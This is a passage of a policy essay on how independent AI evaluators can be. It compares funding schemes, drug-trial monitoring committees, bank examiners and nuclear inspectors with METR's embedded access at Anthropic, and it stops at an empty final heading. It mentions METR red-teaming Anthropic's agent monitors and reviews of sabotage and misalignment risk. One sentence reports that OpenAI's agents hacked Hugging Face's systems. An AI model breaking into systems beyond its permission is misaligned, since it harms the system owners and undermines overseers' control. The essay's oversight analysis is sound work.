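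The limit on revenue from one client, which accounting rules often set at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, is hard to meet because there are few frontier AI companies. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher in AI. They also think these safeguards are not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from a satisfied client, and they called for progress toward other ways of paying by the end of 2026. In November, Kalkar and colleagues still described outside evaluation as usually happening when a company agrees to it or pays for it.

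Several contributors to the 2026 paper work at evaluation organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a bigger market for audits. That is a reason to examine their case for more auditing closely, but less of a reason to doubt the safeguards, because those would restrict their own employers.

A pooled industry levy is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's reform. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a fund that companies pay into without choosing their evaluators, modeled on the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. Even a small levy could raise a useful amount. If five companies with annual revenue of $20 billion each paid 0.1%, the fund would receive:

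5 × $20 billion × 0.001 = $100 million a year

That is similar to the £66 million a year that Brundage and colleagues report for the UK AI Security Institute, which employs more than 100 technical staff. The levy would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a company could stop paying after a bad report. Even then, companies could lobby together for a lower rate or for managers they like. Anthropic's June proposal, under which a system would assign evaluators but developers would still hire them, is closer to what Gujarat adopted in 2015. The proposal would need someone other than the developer to set the fee.

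Donors can start funding evaluators without a new law, and METR already relies on them. But a donation doesn't give an evaluator any right to enter a company, and donors can lose interest. Government funding is easier to combine with legal powers, though it competes with other public spending.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest having insurers pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive works best for ordinary losses, such as damage from a faulty product. An insurer has much less reason to pay for research into a catastrophe too large for any policy to cover.

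### Outside funders have interests too

A donor may own shares in an AI company, or may believe strongly that AI is dangerous and prefer evaluators who agree. A government may want its country's companies to beat foreign competitors, or its armed forces may use their models. Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture by ideology as well as by industry.

Public regulators can depend on industry money too. In several Indian states, pollution boards get more revenue from factory permits than from any other source, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Debadityo Sinha, an environmental policy specialist at Vidhi Legal, told the outlet that the new national agency for auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" unless it was independent.

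No source of money is neutral, but a company has a direct stake in every finding about its own models, while an outside funder may have no stake in most of them. Funders also do less harm if they can't choose the evaluator or change the report, and if the organization can survive losing any one of them. Brundage and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the body that would oversee auditors. They want it to have several sources of funding and a board with substantial representation from outside the AI and auditing industries, whose members more than one government can appoint and remove.

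Gujarat's bonuses also gave auditors no reason to exaggerate, because they rewarded auditors for matching the second measurement, not for finding more pollution. Second checks of AI reports should likewise cover alarming findings as well as reassuring ones. The checkers would also need protection from influence, since Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that Gujarat's checkers might eventually begin to collude with the auditors.

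## Overseers placed inside: trial monitoring committees, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

An embedded evaluator works beside the company's staff for months, whereas Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each factory and medical panel members go home after the meeting. The longer contact gives friendship and habit more time to influence the findings. Some older kinds of overseer are in a similar position to embedded evaluators. Data monitoring committees see a clinical trial's secret results, bank examiners work for years on a single large bank, and nuclear inspectors have offices inside the plants they inspect.

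### Committees that watch a trial's secret results

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor the sponsor's staff know how the new drug is doing until the trial ends, because knowing could influence the trial. Someone still has to check earlier whether the drug is harming people, so a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and at least one statistician reviews the results as they come in and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) traces the idea to 1967, when advisors to the US National Heart Institute concluded that people closely involved in a trial couldn't be fully objective about its interim results. Drug companies widely adopted the practice in the 1990s.

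The 2024 document is a draft that would replace guidance from 2006, and as of July 2026 the FDA still listed it as not in effect. Neither version binds sponsors. Federal rules require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious harm.

The sponsor usually appoints the members and pays them, which would seem to defeat the purpose. The draft relies on other protections:

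- Apart from their fee, members have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. People with strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too.
- A written charter fixes the committee's questions, meetings, data and possible recommendations before anyone analyzes interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrolls.
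- The charter also covers how to remove members or disband the committee, including how to inform the FDA and explain the reasons.
- A statistician who is independent of the sponsor prepares the comparison between treatment groups.
- The sponsor's staff can join an open session on matters such as recruitment, but leave before the committee discusses the results.
- The committee keeps separate minutes of the closed session, which the FDA may request after the trial.

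The charter limits the members' discretion as well as the sponsor's. If researchers test an ineffective drug at five evenly spaced points and stop the first time the p-value falls below 0.05, the repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Committees therefore agree on stopping rules in advance, usually requiring less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. An AI evaluator could likewise agree with the company beforehand on what would count as a serious finding, which would leave less room for self-serving reasoning once the evidence arrives.

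A trial monitoring committee only gives advice, and the sponsor decides what to do. However, the sponsor must investigate a safety warning from the committee and report it to the FDA if the drug may well have caused unexpected serious harm. The FDA also asks sponsors to pass on every safety recommendation, including those the law doesn't require them to report. A sponsor that ignores its committee therefore risks having to explain why to the agency that will decide whether to approve the drug.

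Before these norms settled, around the time of the 2006 guidance, sponsors often tried to make their own employees committee members, or to let them sit in without a vote but with access to the secret results, according to Cytel's *The FDA's New Draft Guidance on DMCs*. Cytel sells services to drug companies and gives no names, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

A better-documented dispute came in March 2021, when AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee told the company and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the federal agency that oversaw the committee, that the figure might be based on outdated data. The agency published the warning within a day, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%. The objection had an effect because the committee answered to a public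 body as well as the company. A committee that reports only to its sponsor has no outside body to warn unless its charter provides one.

A drug company benefits from not seeing interim trial results, because regulators trust a trial less if the company's staff could have tampered with it. That incentive is hard to reproduce in AI, where a company already knows what its models did and its own engineers often collect the logs that an evaluator reads. The nearest equivalent to the independent statistician would be an engineer who works for the evaluator and extracts the records directly from the company's systems.

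To avoid losing expertise, the FDA would let the sponsor's experts speak to the committee in limited, defined settings. The chest physicians tried something similar with their conflicted specialists, but a closed session is easier to enforce than a request not to vote.

### Bank examiners and the New York Fed

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, government employees who work full time on one large bank. The comparison is a good one, but the best-known review of these examiners is unflattering.

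The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. In late spring 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, invited Columbia finance professor David Beim to study its supervision, according to Beim's Senate testimony (2014). Beim's report described a culture of groupthink. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), which carries ProPublica's account of the report, lists the main problems. Managers insisted on consensus and sent findings through layers of vetting that weakened them. Examiners were afraid to make a mistake or contradict a superior. Secrecy gave power to gatekeepers, who used it to protect the banks.

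Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reports Beim's view that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down". According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), one supervisor told the review team that regulatory capture, in which the regulated come to dominate their regulators, had "set in" within three weeks on the job. ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014) reports that New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture" from the report. ICBA represents small banks, which compete with the big ones and have their own reasons to criticize the Fed's treatment of them.

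Beim's evidence came largely from interviews after a disaster, when deference was an easy explanation, and he had no comparison group of tougher supervisors. But the New York Fed had commissioned the report itself and had little reason to want this answer. If the supervisor was right that deference set in within three weeks, moving examiners to another bank every few years would be far too late. Most of the problems lay in the examiners' own institution rather than in friendships at the bank. Some of the people interviewed said the staff who dealt with the banks deferred because they lacked seniority, training and confidence. Frequent rotation could make that worse, because new examiners know less about a bank than its own staff do.

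A later failure fits this diagnosis. In 2009 a team of experts from across the Federal Reserve System recommended a full examination of JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office, where traders later ran up huge losses on derivatives. The New York Fed never carried it out, according to an inspector general's report that the Wall Street Journal covered and National Review quoted. The examiners had the legal right to look, but their institution did not follow up on the recommendation.

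The most famous dispute concerned Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding, and the New York Fed fired her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In some, Fed employees discuss how gently to raise concerns with Goldman.

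The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra over her performance, not her findings. A federal judge had already thrown out her lawsuit because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so no court decided who was right about Goldman's policy. That November, Dudley (2014) answered senators' concerns about regulatory capture in *Testimony on improving financial institution supervision*. The recordings are good evidence of a cautious tone in those meetings, but they can't show whether Segarra's superiors were protecting Goldman or correcting an inexperienced examiner. An outsider would find it just as hard to judge a dispute inside an AI evaluation organization.

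A bank's rating depends partly on who examines it. In a 2014 study, the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi looked at state-chartered American banks, which state and federal agencies examine in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same bank. The schedule didn't depend on the bank's condition, so the difference must have come from the agencies. The economists attributed it partly to state regulators' concern for the local economy, and found no sign that state examiners were seeking jobs at the banks.

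That study measured alternation between agencies, not the transfer of individual examiners, so it doesn't show whether familiarity makes an examiner lenient. But it does suggest that a second overseer with a different employer can expose leniency that the first wouldn't report. Rotation alone may not be enough, since Gujarat's old audits were unreliable even though changing firms was compulsory.

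### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most detailed rules about inspectors' closeness to the companies they inspect. It launched its resident inspector program in 1978 and had about 150 resident inspectors by December 2022, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. They watch control rooms and equipment tests, read logbooks and hear safety complaints from plant workers. Most sites have two inspectors, or three if there are three reactors. Each site must also receive at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times the company can't easily predict.

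Federal regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, require a nuclear plant to provide inspectors with an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identification, security and radiation rules. Anthropic and OpenAI promised the same standard of access in September 2026, but unlike them, a nuclear operator can't withdraw it.

#### How long they may stay

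For decades, nuclear inspectors could spend no more than seven years at one plant. By 1997, NRC staff were weighing the limit's benefit to objectivity against the loss of continuity of experience, and inspectors had been leaving the program at a rising rate for four years (NRC, 1997). In June 2025, Commissioner Hanson voted to extend the limit to ten years because forcing inspectors and their households to move every seven still made the posts hard to fill (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*).

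The Commission approved the change that September and told staff to assess later how this and other changes had affected recruitment and retention (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). It did not ask them to check whether inspectors who stayed longer became more lenient, although the traditional safeguard it had relaxed was meant to prevent that.

Under NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), an inspector normally can't be assigned to the same plant twice. A regional administrator can make an exception after the inspector has spent at least four years in other assignments, but must justify it in writing, considering factors such as whether the plant's senior managers have changed. The rule followed a complaint about an inspector who had served at one plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its operator, and then taken a post at a neighboring plant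 run by the same company. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the posting broke no rule, but that the rules were inconsistent because a 2024 revision had let managers approve repeated postings even without a break, while the seven-year limit remained in the rules.

#### Parties, property and shares

Other rules cover inspectors' daily life in the small communities near plants. NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025) normally bars inspectors from attending company picnics or parties and from accepting a lift to work from the company. They may eat in the staff cafeteria at the usual prices, join the coffee club, and coach a sports team or go to church with plant workers. They may not rent or buy a house from the operator, but may do so from one of its employees through a normal sale at a fair price. An inspector who has a friend at the plant, or whose spouse or child works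 there, must consult a manager, who may change the inspector's duties.

These rules leave room for friendship by distinguishing the contact any neighbor would have from favors the company provides, which is sensible given the evidence on small gifts. AI evaluators would need an equivalent list that covers company retreats, friends on the staff, and housemates who work there.

Certain NRC employees and their spouses and minor children also can't own shares in nuclear companies on a published list. In the year before the 2025 report, 11 employees told the agency that they owned banned shares. The NRC made them sell the shares. Its Office of the Inspector General opened investigations and, in those it had completed, found no evidence that the employees had worked on matters involving those companies. An honor system evidently doesn't stop every violation, but employees could recognize violations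 once they checked their holdings against the list.

#### Watching the inspectors

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" toward a plant, so an inspector who exaggerates problems to look tough isn't objective either. Managers speak to their resident inspectors several times a week, try to watch each of them at work at least once a year, and assess their objectivity in the annual performance review. They consider, for example, whether the inspector independently verifies what the company says. Each resident must also spend at least a week a year inspecting a different plant, which gives them something to compare their own plant with.

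Managers also ask plant executives for feedback on inspections. This can reveal an unfair inspector, but it also gives the company a way to complain about one who is merely thorough. The NRC tells managers to check that complaints are valid before acting on them, a precaution any evaluation organization would also need.

None of this shows that the rules work. NRC staff rated the agency's performance measure "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" red, the worst grade, for 2025. They blamed a government shutdown and expected the rating to recover in 2026. Judging by its name, the measure tracks inspectors' exposure to other plants, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that their findings were impartial. A better test would compare what resident and visiting inspectors report at the same plant, and check whether the gap widens the longer the resident has been posted there.

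Industry can also bypass inspectors and put pressure on their agency's managers. In August 2019, industry representatives met NRC managers privately and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fault that can cause fires. A manager stopped the tests that day. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency later ran them under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. The representatives said they were worried about the test procedures, and the manager agreed, so stopping the tests may have been an honest mistake. But the public had no notice of the meeting, and rules about inspectors' social events and postings would not have applied to it.

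### Which protections need a law

The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Trial monitoring committee | Federal Reserve bank examiner | NRC resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The sponsor | The Federal Reserve, which charges large banks for supervision | The NRC, which recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates |
| Who can remove the overseer | Depends on the charter; the sponsor usually makes the appointments | The Federal Reserve | The NRC |
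| What backs the access | The charter and contracts, except in some emergency research | Federal banking law | Federal regulations |
| Length of stay | Usually one trial, with periodic meetings | Often several years | Up to ten years at one plant |

Industry money supports all three kinds of overseer. A nuclear operator pays for its inspection, but it can't withhold the fee or hire a different inspector, so the payment gives it little influence over a particular finding. A trial sponsor has more control over its monitoring committee, and the committee's charter and the FDA's later review of the drug have to offset that control.

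A private contract could copy many of the protections. An AI company and an evaluator could agree on a charter before the work starts, hold closed sessions without company staff, ban shares and personal favors, and limit how long anyone stays. They could require each evaluator to spend some weeks a year at another developer, although companies that fear leaks to competitors might resist. The contract could also let the company remove an evaluator only for listed reasons and require it to explain the removal to an outside body, as the FDA asks of sponsors in its draft.

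A contract protects an evaluator less than regulation does when the company wants the evaluator gone. Courts usually award money for a broken contract instead of forcing the parties to keep working together, and a company can decline to renew. Long notice periods and published reasons would make removing the evaluator more embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it. By contrast, an operator that shuts out an NRC inspector breaks federal rules and puts its license at risk. A contract such as Anthropic's with METR also can't bind developers that never sign one, and they may be the ones that most need inspection.

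Legal power also has limits, because the government that grants it can use it less. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the Commission's approval in March 2026 of revisions to its inspection program. An NRC staff paper put the resulting cut in direct inspection hours at 38%. Resident inspectors will also take over some work from visiting specialists, so fewer outsiders will see each plant at the same time as residents are allowed to stay longer.

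A legal right of entry would not have fixed the problems Beim described either, because the New York Fed already had one. Evaluation organizations can address those problems without a law or the company's consent. They can require managers to give written reasons for softening a finding, keep the original draft, and let an evaluator who disagrees attach a dissent to the report.

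## METR inside Anthropic

METR works inside Anthropic under a voluntary agreement and, unlike a nuclear inspector, has no legal right of entry. Anthropic chose METR, can end the arrangement and can remove confidential information from METR's reports. However, METR takes no money from Anthropic and has publicly criticized the company's risk reports. METR's publications from the fall of 2026 are some of the first evidence of how independent an evaluator can be on these terms.

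### From outside reviews to employee-like access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents. It had examined Anthropic's safety work for about a year before it got employee-like access. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, it reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. That March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

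In the October 2025 review, METR drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An evaluator who works this way has little chance of finding a record that nobody at the company mentions.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of letting AI do AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its own research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

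Five months later, on October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work.

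EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analyses but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. A company with a veto can suppress a whole report, and the public may never learn that it existed, whereas a company that can only redact has to let the rest of the report appear.

Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. It was in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had hacked that summer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

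Anthropic lists independence among the things evaluators need. By its definition, they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to this standard financially, but it can't operationally because it depends on Anthropic for access.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On October 20, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings. METR's November 5 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research was a bigger test of its independence. The speedup matters because if AI helps build its successors, progress could outpace both safety work and outside oversight.

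The work had begun on August 12, a month before Amodei's pledge, and continued until October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's staff time at about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of work for one person. METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

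*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor got the chance to try those models itself. METR had more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to track models' capabilities. These are the figures that Bot Mutiny reports:

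| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same scores with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

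The table also shows how much discretion an embedded evaluator has. An evaluator could have led with 1.4 to reassure the public or 2.9 to alarm it, without inventing either number. METR chose 2, which fits its main measurement, and published the alternatives, so readers can see where it used its judgment. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with the headline conclusion, which implies that some did not.

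Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that help from AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, and they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not hold for messier work.

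### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further improvement.

METR also read a private version of the report, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied research was running 1.97 times as fast. METR thought that calling this roughly 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2.

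METR was right about this. The figure of 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. Rounding the figure up would not have revealed anything useful to a competitor either.

METR and Anthropic mostly agreed about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

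METR's headline figure doesn't by itself contradict Anthropic's public statement, because the two compare different things. METR compared the current speed with the speed in an earlier period. Anthropic compared it with the speed its researchers would reach without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the speed would have risen only from 1 to 1.2. The speed with AI, divided by the speed without it, is:

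2 / 1.2 = 1.67

That is still below 2. The true ratio would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping researchers in the earlier period. METR's central guesses are therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim, which may be why METR called a breach of the threshold plausible rather than likely.

The episode is an encouraging but mild test of independence. METR publicly criticized Anthropic while METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic let it publish the criticism. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to point out the gap between the public and private versions.

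But METR's doubts about the threshold were close to what Anthropic had already written privately, so METR didn't have to defend a conclusion that the company rejected. Both also thought the risk of catastrophe was low, and nobody had to delay a product because of the findings. A figure showing rapid progress can worry safety researchers but impress investors, so Anthropic had less reason to resist it than to resist a finding that a new model was unsafe to release. No public case has yet tested METR's independence in that way.

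### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers."

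This was a change from earlier in the year. METR had also studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Details of what made its research faster could help competitors speed up theirs, and Amodei's case for slowing down rests on the danger of AI development that moves too quickly. But those details are also worth a lot of money. A company would want to hide them whether it cared only about safety or only about its lead, so an outsider can't infer the motive from the redactions.

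As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This prevents the worst outcome, in which a company removes the inconvenient parts of a report without saying so and the public assumes the report is complete. It also makes redaction embarrassing. Several headlines about the assessment mentioned the missing evidence, and a company that expects such coverage may redact less. The experiments in which advisors could turn down a conflict of interest suggest that publicity works better as a deterrent than as a guide for readers.

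METR's right is much less useful as a guide for readers. Suppose an evaluator finds ten pieces of evidence, seven suggesting a model is dangerous and three suggesting it is safe. The company redacts six of the seven. The evaluator can still publish its verdict that the model is dangerous and warn that important evidence is missing. But the public sees only one piece of evidence for that verdict and three against it. Readers who trust the evaluator will accept the verdict anyway, while those who don't will think the published evidence justifies their distrust.

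A policy of redacting only what helps competitors may remove mostly alarming findings, even if the company does not intend this, because evidence that a model is speeding up research is often the evidence competitors most want.

Describing a redaction does not always make up for the missing information. METR acknowledges that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to put it together. Evidence of this kind leaves the most room for self-serving reasoning. If METR had unknowingly favored Anthropic, the redactions would have hidden that too.

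It also seems that nobody independent decides whether a redaction is justified. For its review of the February risk report, METR saw internal test results and other evidence that Anthropic had left out of the published version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the evaluators did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. A third party with no stake in the company could make that decision, as a judge does when one side in a lawsuit wants to keep a document secret.

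People put a lot of weight on the result despite the gaps. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the redactions but still treated the assessment as major evidence about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz wrote that, by a simple extrapolation, this process could be fully under way in less than a year. When people draw such large conclusions from a report whose best evidence is missing, they rely mainly on METR's judgment, so it matters what might influence that judgment.

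### Donations and free computing

METR has stricter funding rules than most of the medical bodies that advise on drugs. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It is funded mostly by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, with a small contract from the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees, so METR won't need Anthropic's money soon.

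AI companies do give METR free computing, in the form of large numbers of tokens, the units of text in which they measure and charge for model use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the tokens it got for the November assessment mostly for data analysis.

Within days of Amodei's pledge, and a month before Anthropic published its terms, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, attacked the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Gyges's answer was "No." One objection was that refusing cash while accepting tokens, the main product AI companies sell, isn't independence. Gyges did not suspect METR of reselling the tokens, but estimated that it could make many millions of dollars if it did.

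The objection is half right. An evaluator can't test a model without using it, and charging METR for those tests would only move its donors' money to the company. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and these are a subsidy because it would otherwise have to buy them from someone. The subsidy probably influences staff less than the personal gifts in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment did, because it goes to the organization and the staff have come to expect it. Still, with $71 million in commitments, METR could buy the tokens for its general research, or at least publish what the free ones are worth.

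Donors are harder to assess. Gyges traces a chain from Anthropic's investors to METR through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI safety that was formerly called Open Philanthropy:

- Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic.
- Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.
- It funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off.
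- It also funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that recently gave METR $10 million.

Gyges suspects the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof. METR seems to have cut most of its direct ties to Coefficient. If the RAND grant is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total, and METR could survive losing it.

A more general weakness is that METR's rule covers the employees of AI companies but not their investors. METR's published list of supporters includes people from the trading firm Jane Street, technology founders and several foundations, any of which could own part of an AI company, directly or through a fund. An investor who gives to METR has far less control over a particular report than a drug company has over its consultant's fee, because the investor would have to learn that the report was coming, care about its effect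 on the shares and find a way to apply pressure. METR could reduce the risk with little effort by asking its largest donors to declare their holdings in frontier AI companies and publishing the answers.

### Friends, shared offices and future jobs

Rules about money don't affect friendships between METR's staff and people at AI companies. In a report that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". In the same passage, METR disclosed that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some staff from AI labs.

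Gyges thinks this understates the problem and compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who has lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and the managers who control the accountant's career shouldn't have such a history with the client's managers either. Gyges argues that, by that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. The ties also involve funders, since several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient.

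METR's published policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect. This is better than a general statement on a website because readers see the conflict alongside the conclusion. But readers still can't tell how much to correct for a friendship, which is the usual weakness of disclosure.

The FDA asks whether a reasonable person would doubt the advisor's impartiality, which is a good test for such ties. People in a small field are bad at applying it to themselves because they know their friends are honest. Sharing a kitchen with Anthropic employees looks normal to someone who has worked in AI safety for years, but a nuclear inspector couldn't accept a ride to work from the plant. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. The proposal is sensible even if the rest of the essay is wrong, because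 someone outside the field would make the judgment.

Jobs are a more serious concern. The studies of credit analysts suggest why the move Curi reported, from Anthropic to METR, is less worrying than a move from METR to Anthropic would be. If a METR employee discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, METR's policy would require METR to either mitigate the conflict or disclose it in the report. Stock analysts had a similar duty, and Lourie found no sign that those who later joined companies they had covered had complied.

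If an evaluator is in job talks with the host, METR should remove them from the assessment and have a colleague recheck what they have written. Here too, this is better than disclosing the conflict in the report and leaving the evaluator in place, because a colleague can take over their work within a week, whereas nobody can replace a circle of friends. Disclosure alone would make sense only if nobody else understood the evidence.

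### What happens if Anthropic loses patience

Gyges's last objection is that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out if they "don't play nice". Gyges ranks this below the social ties, but it may be the more serious problem, because METR needs Anthropic's permission to examine its unreleased models, whereas it could turn down a donor or move to another building.

METR also needs repeated access. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, it published eight reviews, tests and assessments of Anthropic's models and safety work. An evaluator who expects to return next quarter has more to lose by offending the company than one who visits once. METR has a little less to lose because it also works with other developers, including OpenAI, and would survive if Anthropic excluded it. But six people are about a sixth of its staff, and without access to Anthropic, METR could say much less about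 one of the companies it most wants to study.

So far, Anthropic has not punished METR for criticism. It gave METR more access after the hostile review in May, and the episode may even have helped METR, because a company that wants credit for openness gains little from an evaluator who only praises it. Anthropic also told the public that METR would publish its findings, so ending the arrangement after a bad report would embarrass the company. Neither incentive would protect METR much in a crisis, when a finding might cost Anthropic billions of dollars and the embarrassment would seem small by comparison.

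Gyges also doubts that METR has enough people. METR lists 25 technical staff, more than Gyges jokingly suggests, but the concern is valid. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and half a person-year of work is enough to answer one well-chosen question but not to rule out other problems.

Most of these criticisms are strongest against the claim that METR could supervise Anthropic as a bank examiner supervises a bank. Gyges accuses METR of complicity in that claim for failing to correct it. METR had tried to correct a similar claim in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It explained there that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", and it offered to support government or other auditors instead.

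The misunderstanding has persisted despite the correction. AP (2026) described the November assessment as the work of an "independent monitoring group", which a reader could easily take to mean that someone was watching Anthropic all the time. METR's role has also grown since the earlier post, so it would be useful to have a new statement of what its staff inside Anthropic do not check.

### Publishing the evidence

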